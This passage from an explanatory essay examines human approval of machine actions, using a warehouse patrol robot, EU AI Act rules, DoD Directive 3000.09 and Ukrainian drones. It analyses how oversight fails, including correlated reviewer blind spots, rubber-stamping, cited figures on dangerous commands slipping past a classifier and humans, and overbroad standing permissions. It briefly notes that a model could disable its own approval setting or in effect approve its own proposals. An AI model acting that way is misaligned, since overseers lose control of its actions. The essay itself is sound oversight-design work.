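A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the patrol robot matched the person at gate 4 with a list of banned visitors, two people would have to confirm the match before anyone followed that person because of it. The rule would not apply to a report containing only "Person lying beside gate 4.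 Identity: cannot tell."

The two people confirm only who someone is, so the warehouse would still need a separate approval to follow that person or lock the gate.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police are therefore not automatically exempt. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so losing the second check can have serious consequences.

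These duties do not apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

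### When two approvers are independent

Two separate checks are not necessarily independent. According to a recital to the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both people may come from the same organization, and one may be the system's operator. Separate entries in an automatic log may be enough to record their checks. Two colleagues who looked at the same image on the same screen could therefore meet the requirement.

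If two approvers each miss 20% of wrong proposals and their mistakes are independent, 4% (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. But some proposals are harder to judge than others. In a hypothetical case, each approver misses 5% of the wrong proposals that come with a clear image and 80% of those with a misleading one.

| | Wrong proposals | One approver misses | Two approvers both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
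| **Clear image** | 40 | 40 × 0.05 = 2 | 40 × 0.05² = 0.1 |
| **Misleading image** | 10 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 |
| **Total** | 50 | 10 (20%) | 6.5 (13%) |

One approver still misses 20% overall, and adding a second reduces this only to 13% because the same images misled both people. The two never discussed the case or copied each other.

Anthropic's results show a similar pattern. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers rejected only 6 of those 116, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16. So the commands that the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to catch. Two people with the same training may share even more blind spots than a person and a classifier do.

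Two checks are more independent when they use different evidence. The supervisor could judge the image from camera 2 while the other approver uses a camera on the far side of the gate or asks a guard there. Both should record their answers before seeing each other's, because an approver who knows a colleague has already said yes may look less closely. The other approver also has to be free to disagree, so a trainee's confirmation of his boss's decision may add little.

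Two approvals also take twice as much staff time. At 40 proposals an hour and 60 seconds per check, the two people would spend a combined 80 minutes on each hour's proposals. One unhurried approver with a good view of the gate might be more useful to the warehouse than two who each have half the time they need.

### Responsibility without time or information

The supervisor's name is on the approval record, so she is the obvious person to blame for a bad decision. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in a complex automated system may absorb the blame when the whole system fails.

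Instructions can add to the unfairness. If a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person in charge followed the instructions, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A warehouse can easily write "Always check the live image before approving a lock." But if the robot makes 120 proposals an hour, nobody can follow that rule every time, and after an accident the company would have written proof that the supervisor broke it.

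The approval record should include the conditions under which the approver decided, such as whether the live camera was working, how much time she had and how many other proposals were waiting. At Kenwood High School, for example, investigators had to consider whether the principal could have overlooked the cancellation on her phone.

Such a record does not excuse every mistake. A supervisor was careless if she had three minutes and a clear view of the person but approved the lock without opening the image. If she could never be at fault, her approval would mean little. But if the robot sent proposals faster than anyone could properly check them, the person who set that rate should be held responsible.

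During her shift, the supervisor should also be able to limit how many proposals the robot sends her and to reject one if the screen doesn't show enough to judge it. She should not have to justify the delay to a manager who tracks how fast she clears the queue.

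## Choosing which actions need approval and what happens without an answer

The supervisor can check each proposal properly only if the robot doesn't send her too many. The warehouse therefore has to decide which actions need her approval every time, which the robot may take without asking, and what the robot should do if she never answers.

### Sorting actions by risk

Four questions help with this choice:

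- Does the action restrict where a person can go, touch them, or bring in someone who might do either?
- How bad is the worst likely result if the action is a mistake?
- Can someone undo the action quickly and completely?
- How long can the action wait before the delay itself causes harm?

The robot should need approval each time it takes an action that restricts a person's liberty, affects their body, or has severe or lasting results. It can take mild, reversible actions under a *standing permission*, which an approver gives in advance for a type of action within set limits. Urgency alone shouldn't remove the need for approval, but it determines how fast the request has to reach someone and what the robot does in the meantime.

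| Action | Worst likely result of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Effect on liberty or body | How long it can wait | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speak to the person** | The robot startles or embarrasses someone. | Mostly, with an apology | None | Seconds, if the person is hurt | Standing permission |
| **Follow the person** | A frightened person runs into danger. | The robot can stop, but the fright has happened. | The person may not feel free to leave. | Seconds, before the person is out of sight | Approval each time, with a time limit |
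| **Lock gate 4** | The lock traps an injured person or delays an ambulance. | The bolt reopens, but nobody can recover the lost time. | The person cannot leave. | Seconds, if someone is fleeing | Approval each time |
| **Call the police** | Armed officers confront an innocent person. | Only if the cancellation reaches the officers in time | Officers may detain or injure the person. | Minutes or less | Approval each time |
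| **Emergency stop** | The robot interrupts useful work or blocks a path. | Yes, by restarting | It ends the robot's effect on the person. | It cannot wait. | No approval |

These ratings can change with the circumstances. Locking gate 4 restricts nobody when the whole area is empty. Speaking aloud to someone hiding from an attacker could reveal where they are, so the standing permission for greetings would need an exception for that case.

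### Why stopping needs no approval

An unnecessary stop usually delays work in the warehouse, but an unnecessary lock or pursuit restricts a person's freedom. If the supervisor had to approve a stop, the robot would keep following someone while it waited for her answer, even if her reason for allowing the pursuit no longer applied.

Anyone near the robot should therefore be able to stop it, including the person it is following. If a thief pressed the button, the robot would stop following them, but it could still report the stop, and a guard could take over. Resuming the pursuit would need a new approval because it would put pressure on the person again.

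A stop should end the robot's effect on the person, and as with the excavator, cutting the power does not always do that. Someone behind a locked gate needs the bolt to open, and a robot holding a fire door open should not simply let go of it.

### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate about human control concerns weapons. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the usual definitions. With a *human in the loop*, a system can apply force only after a person authorizes it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts without authorization, but a person supervises and can override it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody authorizes or supervises the use of force.

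The warehouse can combine three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval of each action** | Decides before the robot acts | Locking a gate | It takes time, and she may stop checking carefully. |
| **Standing permission** | Sets limits in advance | Greeting people | The limits may be too broad or out of date. |
| **Supervision with a power to interrupt** | Watches and stops the robot if necessary | Following someone, once she has approved it | She may notice a problem too late. |

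Supervision works only if the supervisor can act before the harm occurs. Suppose she needs five seconds to notice a problem and three to decide, and the robot needs one second to stop. A nine-second response may be fast enough during a two-minute pursuit, but it is too slow to stop a bolt that closes in half a second.

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as *operator-supervised* only if operators can intervene and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. A weapon whose operator can only watch a screen would not meet that definition.

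The same machine can operate under different approval rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission on their own. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack each potential target. A policy change could remove that decision without changing the drone. At the warehouse, the setting that determines whether a lock needs approval should be as well protected as the lock itself. Otherwise, a tired supervisor or the model could turn the requirement off.

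### When a standing permission covers too much

Suppose the supervisor signs this permission at the start of her shift: "Lock any gate if someone suspicious is nearby." The executor would then find a valid approval in her name for every lock. But the model would decide who was suspicious, so it would in effect approve its own proposals. If the robot locked gates 40 times in a month, 38 of them under this permission, the log would show 40 authorized locks, although a person had considered only two.

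Directive 3000.09 lets a *semi-autonomous* weapon attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By the same standard, the supervisor could give permission to follow "the person now beside gate 4" but not "anyone in a gray jacket".

Even approval to attack a specific group can become unclear if the group splits up. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the mission would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

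The patrol robot would have the same problem if the person it was following joined three workers in similar jackets and the four then went in different directions. The robot should stop and ask again, because the supervisor approved following one person and the robot can no longer identify that person.

A good standing permission names the action and the place, limits the number of uses, and expires at the end of the shift. Ordinary code should be able to check its conditions. A permission to "greet each person in aisles 1 to 6 once before 06:00" still requires the robot to recognize people, but it doesn't let the model choose whom to treat as a suspect.

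### When nobody answers

If the supervisor doesn't answer a proposal to lock gate 4, the proposal expires and the gate stays unlocked. The designers also have to decide what the robot, still standing in the aisle, does next.

| Response | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the action** | Locking a gate | A person who needed the action gets no help. |
| **Hold position** | Watching from a distance | The robot blocks an exit or runs out of power. |
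| **Retreat** | Standing close to a frightened person | The robot loses sight of someone who is injured. |
| **Alert another approver** | Any urgent proposal | The other approver may not answer or may know less about the situation. |
| **Take a pre-approved protective action** | Calling an ambulance | A false alarm sends a crew for nothing. |

Passing an unanswered request to someone else is different from treating silence as consent. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on drone defenses includes such a rule for requests to put equipment into service. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The delay brings the request to senior attention but does not approve it. The warehouse could use the same rule with a 30-second limit.

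Refusing to act can itself be dangerous. Suppose the warehouse also has a drone, which hovers over the yard while it waits for permission to follow someone. It has nine minutes of battery left, needs four to fly home and must keep two in reserve:

longest possible wait = 9 − 4 − 2 = 3 minutes

If its software holds position until someone answers, the drone may come down wherever it is, possibly on a person. It should leave for home within three minutes, and it should not need approval to do so. A strong headwind could double the flight home to eight minutes, in which case the drone should have left a minute ago.

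A person who needs medical help presents a different problem, because the robot can be perfectly safe while the person gets worse. Calling an ambulance is not among the robot's four actions, so the warehouse would have to add it. If the person beside gate 4 has not moved, the robot could follow this timetable:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:17:00 | The robot alerts the supervisor and greets the person under its standing permission. |
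| 02:17:30 | Neither has answered. The software alerts a second approver. |
| 02:18:00 | Nobody has answered. The robot calls an ambulance with a prewritten message and stays where it can see the person without blocking the gate. |

Any proposal to lock the gate also expires at 02:18, and the bolt stays open. Silence therefore counts as a refusal to lock the gate, but it sends the ambulance automatically. If the person was only asleep, the crew makes an unnecessary trip, but the greeting gave the person a chance to wake up and answer first.

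Intruders can also exploit automatic actions, because anyone who can cut the guard room's network connection can cause the timeout that triggers them. The warehouse should therefore pre-approve only actions whose results it could accept if an intruder triggered them. An unnecessary ambulance call may be acceptable, but opening every gate in the building would not be, unless there was a fire.

### A rule for ending an attack

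A *safe state* is the condition a machine enters when it cannot safely continue. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for weapons, though it does not use this term. A weapon must complete an attack within a period and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

An equivalent rule for the patrol robot would end a pursuit at the edge of the approved area unless the supervisor extended her permission. The directive does not cover unarmed robots, so the warehouse could use it only as a model. The directive's rule also settles only whether an attack continues, so a drone's designers need a separate plan for where it lands after breaking off an attack.

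The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it does not treat constant refusal as safety either.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the same is true of the 2023 text.

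"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The vagueness lets one policy cover very different weapons, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

The directive's strictest approvals apply to the weapon itself rather than each individual attack. An *autonomous* weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates it, normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. These approvals are closer to a company's decision to buy a patrol robot than to the supervisor's decision about gate 4.

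Some weapons don't need this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships. The defensive exemptions cover only attacks on equipment (*materiel*), so they don't cover a system that selects people as targets. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch (2023) recommends limiting these waivers and conducting the reviews openly. It also points out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

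### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by about 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending before the deadline. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since, so the 2023 version may no longer be current.

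In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg News reviewed. The doctrine foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It cites the speed of future wars as a reason and allows that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future.

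Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

Practice also does not always follow written policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten cannot represent the rest. But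 a human on the loop has to monitor the system, so the three answers are a reason for concern.

### Target volume and speed in Ukraine

The Cipher Brief describes two Ukrainian systems that strain human review in different ways. One, Avengers, analyzes video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may start to approve its results without examining them, but gives no figures on how often this happens in Ukraine.

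The number of targets does not by itself make review impossible. At one minute each, 12,000 checks a week would take 200 hours, the full working time of five people. At ten minutes each, they would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people. An army short of soldiers might not be able to spare 50 analysts, and targets may arrive in bursts or move before anyone looks at them, but more reviewers or fewer proposals would ease this strain.

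Ukraine designed the Octopus interceptor drone to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. If 60 drones arrived within two minutes, someone who had to approve every interception would have two seconds for each. Extra staff could share the work, but that would not solve the problem, because some drones might still get through while each person studied a screen.

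### The case for faster automatic action

The Cipher Brief recommends reserving approval of each action for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised automatic systems for urgent defense. When a drone is about to hit an apartment building, the people inside can die while the system waits for approval, and an operator with two seconds to decide may add only delay. A commander who sets the rules beforehand has time to consider which aircraft the system may attack, where, and what it must avoid. On this view, the commander has exercised human judgment when it is most useful.

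Supporters also argue that requiring approval where nobody can properly review the proposals is dishonest, because it puts an operator's name on decisions the machine has in effect already made. They say openly automatic action would at least direct attention to the people who designed the system and set its limits.

Autonomy may protect soldiers too. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. But remote control can also move operators out of danger. Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. The argument for autonomy is stronger where the enemy can jam the radio link, although people can still decide before contact is lost. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, and the drones could continue after losing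 the signal, according to Just Security.

### The case for mandatory approval

A system that acts automatically can repeat a mistake faster than anyone can correct it. An operator who mistakes a farmer for a soldier endangers one person, but if software has a faulty rule for recognizing soldiers, every drone that uses it may attack farmers until someone notices the pattern. Requiring human approval slows the attacks, which gives people time to notice.

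Overloaded reviewers are not a good reason to abolish review. If analysts cannot examine 12,000 targets a week, the army can hire more analysts or attack fewer targets. Attacking fewer may be a military disadvantage, but supporters of mandatory approval would accept that to have a person consider each decision to kill.

People who object to letting a machine decide whether to use force against someone can still accept that it might make fewer errors than a person. They believe the decision should belong to a person who can be held responsible for it. A commander who approved general rules last week never considered the particular man now in front of the weapon. For similar reasons, Human Rights Watch calls for national laws and an international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

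This argument is strongest when the target is a person. Octopus attacks drones, so a mistake may destroy only a machine. However, falling wreckage or an attack on an aircraft with people aboard could still kill someone.

### Disagreements about facts and about authority

Part of the dispute concerns error and delay, which people can measure. Suppose *q* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that an approver catches, *H* is the harm from a wrong action and *D* is the harm from delaying a right one. Approval then prevents more harm than it causes if:

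*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

If 10% of proposals are wrong and approvers catch 80% of them, *H* has to be more than about 11 times *D*. If approvers catch only 13.6%, the rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, *H* has to be more than about 66 times *D*. The formula leaves out good proposals that approvers reject by mistake, and including them would make approval look worse.

Tests could therefore change some people's minds. Evidence that operators rarely catch errors in two seconds would support automatic interception, and evidence that an interceptor often mistakes passenger aircraft for drones would support requiring human approval. People may still disagree about how many minutes of delay are as bad as one wrongful detention, because that depends on their values.

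If a machine never made mistakes, *q* would be zero and the formula would never favor approval. Someone who still wanted a person to approve each attack on a human being would be making a claim about authority. Better accuracy figures won't settle that claim, or whether a commander's advance permission counts as a decision to use force against a particular person.

People also disagree about who should write the rules. Kelly's provision would have Congress set a limit on the Pentagon, while the directive is the Pentagon's own policy. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other topics. The dispute also raises the question of how much say an AI model's supplier should have.
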